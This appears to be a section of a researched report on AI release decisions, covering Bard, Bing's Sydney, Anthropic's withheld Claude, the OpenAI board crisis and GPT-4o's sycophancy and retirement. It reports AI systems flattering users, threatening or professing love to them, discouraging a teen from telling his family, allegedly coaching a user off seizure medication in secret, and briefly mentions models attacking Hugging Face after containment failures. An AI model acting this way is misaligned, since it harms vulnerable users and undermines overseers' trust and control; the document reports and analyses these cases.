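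Google then asked about 80,000 employees to test Bard before it opened to the public. Bloomberg obtained screenshots of some of their comments. One tester called Bard "a pathological liar" and another called it "cringe-worthy", according to *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say*, Insurance Journal's reprint of the Bloomberg story. Digital Trends reports that one employee warned that Bard's advice on scuba diving "would likely result in serious injury or death". According to Futurism, nearly 7,000 workers saw a February note that called Bard "worse than useless" and asked Google not to launch it.

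These comments do not show how often Bard went wrong, because among 80,000 testers some will be scathing about almost any product. More seriously, Bloomberg reported that Google's risk reviewers concluded shortly before the launch that Bard's answers could do harm, and that Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, overruled them, according to PC Gamer's *Google employees reportedly begged it not to release 'pathological liar' AI chatbot*. Bloomberg also described Google's ethics staff as demoralised and said managers had told them not to get in the way. In 2021 Google had promised to double the size of that team.

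Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March. "Things will go wrong," Pichai told employees in a memo that day, Fortune (2023) reported. Google says it had improved LaMDA's safety and accuracy, so Bard was not simply the chatbot it had rejected in 2020. But Bard still invented facts, which was one reason Google had kept LaMDA in the laboratory, and the biggest change since then was that a competitor's chatbot had become popular.

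### Microsoft keeps Sydney running

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter in March 2016 as a research project on conversation. Within 24 hours users had got it to post racist and sexist slurs, and Microsoft took it offline and apologised. The company said it would bring Tay back only when it was confident it could better anticipate malicious users (International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*).

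Microsoft began testing the Bing chatbot's precursor, codenamed Sydney, in India in late 2020. In the summer of 2022 OpenAI, in which Microsoft was a major investor, shared a much stronger, unreleased model with it. Microsoft's *Building the New Bing* calls the model "game-changing" and credits it with inspiring the new search engine. Microsoft opened the chatbot to people on a waiting list in February 2023.

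Within days, users were publishing alarming conversations. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, chatted with the program for two hours on 14 February. It said it was in love with him and urged him to leave his wife (Fortune, 2023). It told a Washington Post journalist that it felt "betrayed and angry" (Prakash, 2023). The Decoder reports that it also regularly threatened users.

Microsoft could have anticipated this behavior. On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT's release, someone using the name Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's own support forum about a rude new chat mode in Bing. The program had called the user "either ignorant or stubborn" and added that it did not want any feedback. Willison (2023) quotes the post in *20th February 2023* and links to an archived copy because the forum has since gone offline. Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the replies were genuine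 but noted that they resembled what Roose and others saw. The Indian tests used earlier models, so the complaint did not prove that the new version would behave the same way, but it was a good reason to check.

OpenAI gave a more direct warning early in 2023. It cautioned Microsoft against rushing OpenAI's technology into Bing without more training and suggested moving more slowly, the Wall Street Journal reported that June, citing people familiar with the partnership. HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency team, reproduces an account of the report. Microsoft went ahead anyway. According to Thurrott's *Report Details Internal Conflicts Over Microsoft's AI Push*, some of Microsoft's own staff also wanted to wait and learn from how people used ChatGPT, partly because they worried that it would overshadow Bing.

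OpenAI had an interest in slowing Bing's release, because a delay would have meant less competition for ChatGPT. It did not repeat the warning in public, and in February it joined Microsoft in arguing that this kind of feedback was one reason to release the technology. But the warning was specific, and it came from the company that had built the model. If the Journal's account is right, Microsoft knew before the launch that its supplier thought the model needed more training.

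Microsoft kept the chatbot running but shortened its conversations. *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft's post on the first week, explained that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model or lead it to copy a user's tone. The post also reported that 71 per cent of ratings for the AI's answers were positive, and argued that developing such a product "can't be done solely in the lab". On 17 February Microsoft limited users to 5 questions per conversation and 50 questions a day.

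Less than a week later Microsoft raised the limits to 6 questions a conversation and 60 a day, because many users wanted longer chats back. In May Microsoft (2023) ended the waiting list, citing "tremendous customer adoption". By 1 June the limits were 30 and 300, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*. Microsoft said it was still improving the model, but it gave demand and popularity as the reasons for these steps and cited no test showing that the chatbot had become more stable.

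### Why Microsoft withdrew Tay but not Bing

Microsoft kept Bing running partly because its problem was easier to contain than Tay's. Tay posted in public under Microsoft's name, and anyone on Twitter could provoke it in a few messages. Bing went wrong mostly in long private conversations. Only about 1 per cent of its chats ran to 50 messages or more, and most users found what they wanted within 5 questions, so a cap on chat length removed much of the embarrassment with little disruption. The cap did not change the underlying model, but it was much easier to impose than any safeguard available for Tay.

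Microsoft also had much more to gain from Bing in 2023 than it had from Tay, an experiment with no customers. Bing gave Microsoft a chance to take users from Google, the most profitable search engine in the world. ChatGPT had shown how many people wanted to talk to a chatbot, and Google had just announced its own. Withdrawing Bing then would have returned public attention to those two rivals.

The two Microsoft cases differed in all these ways at once, so comparing them does not reveal how much each difference mattered. Google had no easy fix like Microsoft's cap, yet it reversed its position within months of ChatGPT's success. That suggests competition would have mattered a lot at Microsoft even without the cap. The timing of the cap also fits the prediction that companies act fastest when they are embarrassed. Microsoft imposed it three days after Roose's conversation, but nearly three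 months after the complaint on its own forum.

Microsoft's launch may have made Google less careful. In Fortune (2023), Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, asked whether Microsoft had known in November how badly the chatbot could behave and had "powered through" anyway, forcing Google to abandon its caution to compete. He said he could hardly believe it. Google had begun to loosen its reviews before Bing's launch, so ChatGPT was probably the larger influence, but Google chose to announce Bard the day before Microsoft's event.

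### Anthropic's first Claude

Anthropic trained its first Claude in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and chose not to release it. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that the company preferred to use Claude for safety research and began to offer it to customers once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Dario Amodei later said in a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic was also unsure of the model's safety properties and did not want to start a race. He put the delay at roughly six months. Anthropic kept running the model during that time to study it instead of selling it.

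In *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 TIME profile, Perrigo writes that the decision probably cost the company billions of dollars, but he does not explain that figure. NDTV reported that in 2026 Amodei called the decision "very commercially expensive" and said Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI. Nobody can check how much the decision cost, and Anthropic, which had about 50 employees in 2022, might have struggled to serve millions of users even if Claude had caught on as ChatGPT did.

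Amodei estimates that the world "gained a few months" from his decision. That is plausible as an upper limit, since ChatGPT appeared about three months later. But Microsoft was already working with OpenAI's new model that summer, so other companies would soon have released strong chatbots whatever Anthropic did. Perrigo reports that Amodei suspects he was right but does not consider the matter clear-cut.

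Among the companies in these years, Anthropic came closest to giving up income to protect outsiders when it held back Claude. It had no advertising business to defend and no scandal to escape. But the income was far from certain, because nobody had yet shown that a chatbot could attract millions of people, and no rival was selling a similar product. After OpenAI did both, Anthropic released Claude within four months. Amodei has said openly that Anthropic could release its model because the arms race had already started.

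The decision also improved Anthropic's reputation. Perrigo found that many people in AI safety took it as a sign that the company put safety before money and fame. This does not make the motive insincere, since Amodei could not have known in 2022 that ChatGPT would make his restraint famous. But the trust Anthropic gained made up for part of what it gave up, because trust helps a company hire researchers who worry about AI and get a hearing from governments.

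Holding a model back has since become harder for Anthropic, because it now has customers and investors who expect each new version. In February 2026, Amodei said the company was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made this even harder, according to Fortune (2026).

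## OpenAI's board and the dismissal of Sam Altman, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a non-profit to limit commercial pressure. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. The non-profit later created a business that could take investors' money, and kept control of that business. By 2023 the business was worth tens of billions of dollars. Microsoft held a minority stake and had agreed to invest $10 billion in cash and computing credits, but it had no seat on the board.

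The non-profit's directors owed their duty to the mission, and a cap limited how much investors could earn. In terms of the earlier calculation, the directors were supposed to count L, the harm to everyone, as well as W, the company's own possible loss. They could easily enforce their judgement because the bylaws let a majority remove any director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting.

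In November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, its president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at a Washington research centre. Three other directors had left, which reduced the majority needed to dismiss Altman from five votes to four.

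### Five days in November

Around noon in San Francisco on Friday 17 November, the board dismissed Altman on a video call, having told him five to ten minutes beforehand. It announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" and that it no longer had confidence in him. It gave no examples. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman resigned within hours, as did three senior researchers, including Jakub Pachocki.

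By Saturday, investors were pressing for Altman's return. The directors agreed in principle to resign and let him come back, but a deadline passed without a deal. On Sunday Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediating. Murati, whom the board had promoted two days earlier, wanted to rehire both men, but the board looked for another chief executive. Two technology executives reportedly turned the job down, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei refused to discuss a deal that might have merged the two companies. The board chose Emmett Shear, former chief executive of the video-streaming site Twitch.

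Microsoft then hired Altman, Brockman and several of the researchers who had resigned to run a new AI team. On Monday 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board did. Sutskever signed too and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal. By 22 November Altman was chief executive again. D'Angelo stayed on an interim board with the economist Lawrence Summers and Bret Taylor, a former chief executive of Salesforce, who became chair. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and Altman and Brockman did not get their seats back. Altman also agreed to an investigation of his conduct.

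### What the board says it was not told

Toner gave a fuller explanation in May 2024, six months after the dismissal. She said Altman had withheld information from the board, including about the release of ChatGPT and his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, and had given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She also said two executives had told the board about psychological abuse by Altman and provided screenshots of what they called lying and manipulation.

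More evidence came out in spring 2026, when a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, went to trial. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning the charity's purpose to enrich themselves. Shivon Zilis, a director when OpenAI released ChatGPT, testified that the company had not told the board beforehand, California Insider reported. She is close to Musk, but her testimony matches Toner's account. McCauley said the directors lacked a "high degree of confidence that we were informed", according to Courthouse News.

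Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a faster version of GPT-4, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. OpenAI announced the model less than two weeks before the board dismissed Altman. Molo asked David Schizer, an expert on non-profit governance, to assume the claim was true, and Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct (The Mendocino Voice (2026)). His answer is therefore not evidence that the conduct occurred.

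Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified about another missed review. She said Microsoft had used GPT-4 in Bing in India before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial* (2026). Microsoft's first Indian tests of its chatbot used older models, so she was presumably describing a later test. Because a partner deployed the model, the case shows how a board could lose track of a release even if its chief executive were frank.

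The jury sided with Altman and OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal (KTVU's *Live updates*, 2026). The jurors decided Musk's claims against the company, not whether the directors had been right to dismiss Altman.

### Candour or safety?

Several people involved have said that the dismissal was not about safety. According to an internal memo obtained by Axios, it was not a response to "malfeasance", and Shear denied that disagreements over safety had led to it. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that Altman's behaviour "did not mandate removal". OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and said concerns about product safety had not caused it. Altman rejoined the board that month.

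This conclusion is narrower than it may seem, since a board can have good reasons to dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to. WilmerHale's reasoning is also hard to assess because, according to The New Yorker, nobody released a written report. Altman recalls that the new directors received oral briefings, but a person involved disputes this.

The evidence about Altman's management is more detailed than the evidence about any particular model. At the board's request, Sutskever and others had compiled a dossier of about 70 pages accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Murati testified in 2026 that she had worried about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026)). Sutskever also had a personal grievance, because Altman had reduced Sutskever's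 role in October 2023. Sutskever then took his complaints to other directors.

On 22 November 2023, news reports offered another explanation for the dismissal, that staff had warned the board about Q*, a secret project whose model could reportedly do school-level mathematics. Toner has given other reasons, and neither she nor McCauley has said publicly that the board acted to stop a dangerous model. The dismissal is therefore poor evidence of how a board would respond to such a model.

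But candour and safety are hard to separate at a company like OpenAI. Part of the complaint concerned what the directors were told about safety reviews, and directors who can't trust those reports can't tell whether a model is dangerous. The dossier also accused Altman of misleading the board about safety. The directors probably dismissed him because they thought they could no longer supervise him, including on safety.

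### Why the board gave way

The board used its legal power to dismiss Altman, but it lost the dispute because the people and money OpenAI needed could go elsewhere.

Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat to resign believable. Nadella offered to set up a project for Altman, Brockman and anyone else who left, so employees could expect to resign without losing a salary or having to move to a competitor with different plans. He testified that he wanted to prevent OpenAI's collapse, which would have endangered Microsoft's investment, California Insider reported. Staying also became less attractive as more people signed the letter, because anyone who stayed would have had few colleagues and an employer with an uncertain future.

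Employees also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to lead a purchase of existing shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale at risk. An employee with shares worth $1 million at that price might be able to sell some of them if Altman returned, but they might be worth almost nothing if most of the staff left. The sale went ahead after he came back.

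Nobody knows how many people signed mainly for the money. Some admired Altman, and many may have wanted to save a project they believed in. Toner said many employees feared retaliation if they did not support him. The board had also given them little reason to take its side, since it accused Altman of a lack of candour without describing any incident. Staff had to weigh that vague charge against the likely end of their company.

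If the directors had refused to reinstate Altman, they might have kept the charity and the model weights but lost nearly everyone who knew how to work with them. Microsoft already used OpenAI's models in its own products, and it would have employed the same researchers under directors who answered to shareholders. Closing OpenAI would therefore have reduced the danger only if it slowed that work down. The directors could defend reinstating him on the grounds of OpenAI's mission as well as on commercial grounds.

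Altman has called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and said he could have had a much easier life at Microsoft. But the episode strengthened his position, because any later director who considered removing him would know that most of the staff had been ready to leave with him.

### What replaced the old board

OpenAI formed a Safety and Security Committee in 2024. Altman sat on it at first but stepped down when the company made it an independent committee of the board that September. OpenAI named Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. The other members were D'Angelo, the retired US Army general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and it could delay a release until they had dealt with its concerns.

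OpenAI then proposed to free its business from the non-profit's control, which would have made it easier to raise money. The attorneys general of Delaware, where the charity was incorporated, and California, which supervised its assets, could object. OpenAI gave up that plan in 2025 and kept the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of a new public benefit corporation, a type of company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit.

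On 28 October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California announced that they would not object to OpenAI's recapitalisation, subject to conditions. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises the conditions. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which the state and OpenAI signed, gives the California terms in full.

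| | November 2023 | After October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | The non-profit's board | The Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors |
| Investors' profits | Capped | No cap |
| Directors' duty | To the mission | On safety and security, to the mission alone; on other matters, investors' interests can count too |
| Stopping a release | Through the board's general control | The committee can halt one, even if the company's own risk limits allow it |

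The rule on directors' duties is the most unusual part. When the company's board decides a safety question, it is not allowed to consider shareholders' financial interests. On paper, the directors must therefore ignore both G, the company's gain from a model, and W, except where these affect the mission. The Foundation's wealth makes this difficult, because its shares in the company, worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, fund its charitable work. A director could sincerely believe that a profitable release serves the mission by funding research into diseases.

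The committee belongs to the Foundation. Kolter may not join the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and must receive the information its directors get. California also required a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has to tell the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority.

*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the change, called the outcome contrary to the charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the original plan. The critics' main worry was that the Foundation would not use its powers, since at first everyone on its board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The agreement required the Foundation to have, within a year, a second director who served only on its board. Paul Christiano,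 an AI safety researcher, took that seat in September 2026. According to the critical scorecard *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), he and Kolter were then the only two of the Foundation's 11 directors not on both boards.

The power to halt also leaves a gap, because it applies to "the release of models or AI systems", and a model that only OpenAI's staff use has not been released in the ordinary sense. The approval right covers safety practices in development as well as deployment, so it may extend to internal use. But OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which decisions count as matters of safety and security.

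### Whether the committee has used its power

In November 2025 Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could request delays until the company had taken certain precautions. He would not say whether the committee had ever done so, citing the confidentiality of its work (The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*).

He answered under oath in May 2026, at the Musk trial. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the transcript, in which he said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay". On many other occasions, he said, it had held up a model by asking for more information or data before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back.

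The committee has used its power to delay models at least twice. Public accounts do not show which models it delayed, for how long or why. They also do not show that it has ever permanently stopped a release or overruled managers who wanted to go ahead. The lack of resistance from managers could mean that they respect the committee, or that it asked for little. A week's delay may cost a company almost nothing, while the 2023 board risked losing nearly the whole business.

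The committee's part in the largest decisions of 2026 is also unclear. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that September, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained the decision publicly (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The committee may have agreed to the decision or even asked for it, but this doesn't prove that it can stop a model against the company's wishes.

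The Foundation's committee is supposed to check the company's safety decisions, but it may not know enough to do so. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. It is not publicly known whether the members had heard about earlier containment failures before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. At the trial Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff and may not have meant to deny the Foundation's supervisory role, but the description is odd given the committee's responsibilities.

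Financial ties may also weaken the directors' independence. According to the scorecard, Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held personal stakes in the chip company Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the 2025 agreement. D'Angelo was one of the committee's original members. His stake does not show that he favoured a release, but extra computing power is most valuable to a company that keeps launching models.

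The attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI breaks the agreement, which gives the Foundation's directors a reason the 2023 board lacked to take their duties seriously. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed over the July attack, names both the Foundation and the company as defendants. But a court usually acts after something has gone wrong, and a judge can't make employees stay if they disagree with a decision to halt a model.

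OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's control over directors and the committee's contractual rights would survive the sale. Even if they do, the timing of a decision to halt a model could matter as much as the legal terms. In 2023, the directors dismissed Altman while employees were waiting to sell their shares. A committee that halted an important model just before a public listing would face the same financial pressure, with far more money involved.

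## GPT-4o: removal, return and retirement, 2025 to 2026

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, from May 2024 to August 2025, longer than any other model except the original, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). OpenAI came to worry about the danger in how the model talked to users, some of whom were lonely, delusional or suicidal. Customer complaints normally give a company a reason to fix a fault, but many of GPT-4o's users liked the way it talked to them.

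OpenAI kept training GPT-4o after its launch and by May 2025 had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness, each with new weights. OpenAI could therefore withdraw one version and bring back an earlier one under the same name.

### The April 2025 update

OpenAI trained each update partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals, such as whether an answer was correct, safe and liked by users. For the April version, it added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so this rewarded agreement. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new signal and other changes probably weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the habit of flattering and agreeing with users.

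Engineers made many candidate versions and kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, which compare how different groups of users respond to different versions. A version that staff called HH won. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, their New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former staff.

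OpenAI's other tests also looked good, but none of those required for a launch measured sycophancy. Its safety tests mostly checked whether the model would help malicious users. Yet OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

The objection came from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which tried each version by hand. A member of the team said HH felt off. It was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers worried more about tone and style, while others said the model "felt" slightly off. The difference matters because managers can more easily excuse overruling a vague unease than a specific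 diagnosis. In both accounts, expert testers had doubts and OpenAI launched the update anyway.

OpenAI says it released the update because the users who tried the model liked it, and that this was "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was letting test results overrule the testers' judgement. A delay would probably have done little harm, because OpenAI could have left the existing version in place while it investigated, though a company can't stop every update because someone dislikes its tone.

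The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. They soon posted examples of absurd praise, including ChatGPT's praise for the potential of a "soggy cereal cafe". Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions it adds to every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

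The earlier version, called GG, dated from late March and was also too flattering, though less so. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had this problem. OpenAI took three days to start withdrawing the later version, which had become a public joke. It kept GG in service until August because GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than the versions before it.

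OpenAI promised to treat personality problems, deception and invented facts as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes invite volunteers to try a version early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

OpenAI also said that more people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. Some of its staff had worried about such use since 2020. Replika, a chatbot companion app, was then using OpenAI's technology, and some users said they needed their companions to manage depression or suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, found that the underlying model sometimes gave disturbing answers about eating disorders and suicide. She argued that letting Replika use it was risky, but colleagues replied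 that adults should be able to do as they liked. Krueger later said that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

### Replacement and return

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed the old model for most users without notice. GPT-5 flattered users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. During the launch presentation, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Thousands of people protested online within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and one student told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, and paying customers could choose GPT-4o again within days.

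*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from nine days of the protest. About 27 per cent expressed an attachment to the model, for example as a friend or companion, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work. Some posts did both. Many also objected to losing the choice of model, and Lai argues that this turned private grievances into a protest about users' rights. But the posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who write under a protest hashtag are not typical users.

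Who protested probably mattered more than how many did. OpenAI says it acted on feedback from a subset of its Plus and Pro subscribers, who had paid partly for a choice of models and could cancel. Restoring an old model for them cost OpenAI only the hosting. Microsoft had similarly allowed longer Bing chats in 2023 after users complained about its limits.

In September 2025 OpenAI began moving sensitive or emotional conversations to another model, regardless of which model the user had selected. This let it reduce the danger while keeping the subscribers. It also interrupted the conversations that the most attached users valued most, and they complained about that too.

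### How many people were at risk

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so that is about 1.2 million people a week. The same share showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07 per cent, or about 560,000, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The groups overlap, so the figures cannot be added together.

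OpenAI warned that such rare conversations are hard to count. A detection system that wrongly flagged one user in 1,000 would produce 800,000 false cases, and would miss people who hide their intentions. The figures also do not show that ChatGPT made anybody suicidal, since any group of 800 million people includes many in crisis. GPT-5 was the default by then, so most of these users were not talking to GPT-4o. The estimate does show how many vulnerable people a bad answer could reach.

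There is fairly good evidence that GPT-4o gave more bad answers than its successor. Clinicians recruited by OpenAI compared GPT-4o with the October version of GPT-5 on deliberately difficult conversations and found that GPT-5 gave 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers about suicide and self-harm, 42 per cent fewer about emotional reliance and 39 per cent fewer about other mental health problems. OpenAI ran the comparison, and the clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. But Stanford psychiatrists working with Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, also found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

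### The lawsuits

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Nobody can calculate a rate from these cases without knowing how many similar people had no crisis, or recovered with the chatbot's help.

The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. Court records quoted by PolitiFact include a reply in which ChatGPT compared itself with Raine's brother and ended, "Still listening. Still your friend." The Times reported that ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. After the suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations and said it was working to make ChatGPT more supportive in a crisis.

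By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits, and a year later there were dozens of private suits of various kinds. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states also present the sycophancy as a way to manipulate users and get them to use the product more often and for longer. Their complaints cover ChatGPT in general, so not all of them would depend on what GPT-4o did.

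OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. It also said it wants rules for the whole industry, "not just one company" (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)). According to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*, the allegations may concern events before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers.

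In another suit, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, allege that GPT-4o drew up a schedule for stopping her seizure medication over about 25 days and urged her to hide it from her doctors. She died on 12 February 2026, the day before OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that she had used an older version, that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent attention, and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care (Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026)). The allegations are unproven, and OpenAI had not yet answered them in court (IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*).

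If the parents are right about the dates, the schedule began in mid-January, months after OpenAI started moving sensitive conversations to other models. The system that moved them may not have classified a calm discussion of a dose as sensitive. OpenAI's reply also leaves the company to explain why, if newer models are safer, it kept offering the older one for six months after replacing it.

### Retirement

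OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, along with several other old models. It said that its newer models now had the warmth and creative abilities that users had missed, that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring old models would let it concentrate on the ones most people used. It did not mention suicide, delusions or the lawsuits.

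Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) put the 0.1 per cent at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. If OpenAI meant 0.1 per cent of its 800 million weekly users, it would be 800,000. OpenAI had brought the model back only for paying customers, so the share was higher among people who could choose it. Even so, by February GPT-4o had few users and a successor, so OpenAI gave up fairly little by retiring it.

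Other companies could still build GPT-4o into their own products through OpenAI's API. On 17 February OpenAI removed the API version that followed ChatGPT's updates. The newest version left was a fixed snapshot from November 2024, which predated the updates that made the model more flattering in spring 2025. Removing the later version was sensible on safety grounds, though OpenAI did not present it as a safety measure.

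### Whether OpenAI should have kept it

The best argument for keeping GPT-4o is that most of its users came to no known harm and many said it helped them. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who called it "a friend of my heart" and cried all morning after losing it. A user in Lai's study called the sudden removal a huge blow to a creative business. Removing a companion can also do harm, and it may most hurt the fragile people OpenAI was trying to protect. Those who wanted the model back were mostly adults who had already paid for it.

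The main argument against keeping GPT-4o available is that its replies could be dangerous to people who were in no state to judge them. Flattery also makes users' praise of the product less reliable as evidence. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who considers the attachment itself a safety concern, because a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. Taken too far, this argument would justify dismissing any satisfied customer. But waiting does have a drawback, because the longer a company hosts such a model, the more people become attached to it. Wu quotes a member of OpenAI's technical staff who called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" in November 2025 and hoped it would die soon.

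The case for removal seems stronger, but it does not justify how OpenAI handled it. In August it gave users no notice, and then it kept the model for six months without announcing an end date. If it had announced in August that GPT-4o would be retired in two or three months, people would have had time to adjust and fewer would have been exposed to its faults, though OpenAI might still have lost some subscribers.

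### The weight given to engagement

In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience-measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT, according to Nick Turley, who became head of the product in 2025. He recalled that some colleagues asked why that mattered. By April 2025 the share of users who came back daily or weekly was an important measure of an update's success, and HH did well on it. In explaining the launch, OpenAI stressed that users liked HH and did not mention whether they came back. The claim about daily return comes from four anonymous employees, who agreed with one another.

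That October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen. He wrote that the new, safer ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a goal of raising daily users 5 per cent by the end of the year. The same month, Altman announced that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and would let customers choose a friendlier personality. The Decoder notes that he had often named *Her*, a film about a man's romance with an AI system, as a guide for the company.

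The record does not show that managers knew HH, the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, would harm people and released it to increase use. OpenAI withdrew it despite its good engagement numbers, and later replaced GPT-4o with a less warm model that some customers disliked. But when it released HH, OpenAI gave more weight to measured engagement than to its testers' unease, which had not been quantified.

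OpenAI says it pursues "healthy engagement" and that people come back because ChatGPT is useful. The return rate alone can't confirm this, because it doesn't distinguish someone who comes back to finish a report from someone who has stopped seeing friends. OpenAI had reason to know the difference mattered. In late 2024, its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 981 people who used ChatGPT for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study does not prove that heavy use caused the harm, since lonely people may simply use ChatGPT more. Either way, a company that tries to increase daily use will treat heavy use by its most troubled customers as a success.

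## Claude Mythos Preview: access for selected customers, 2026

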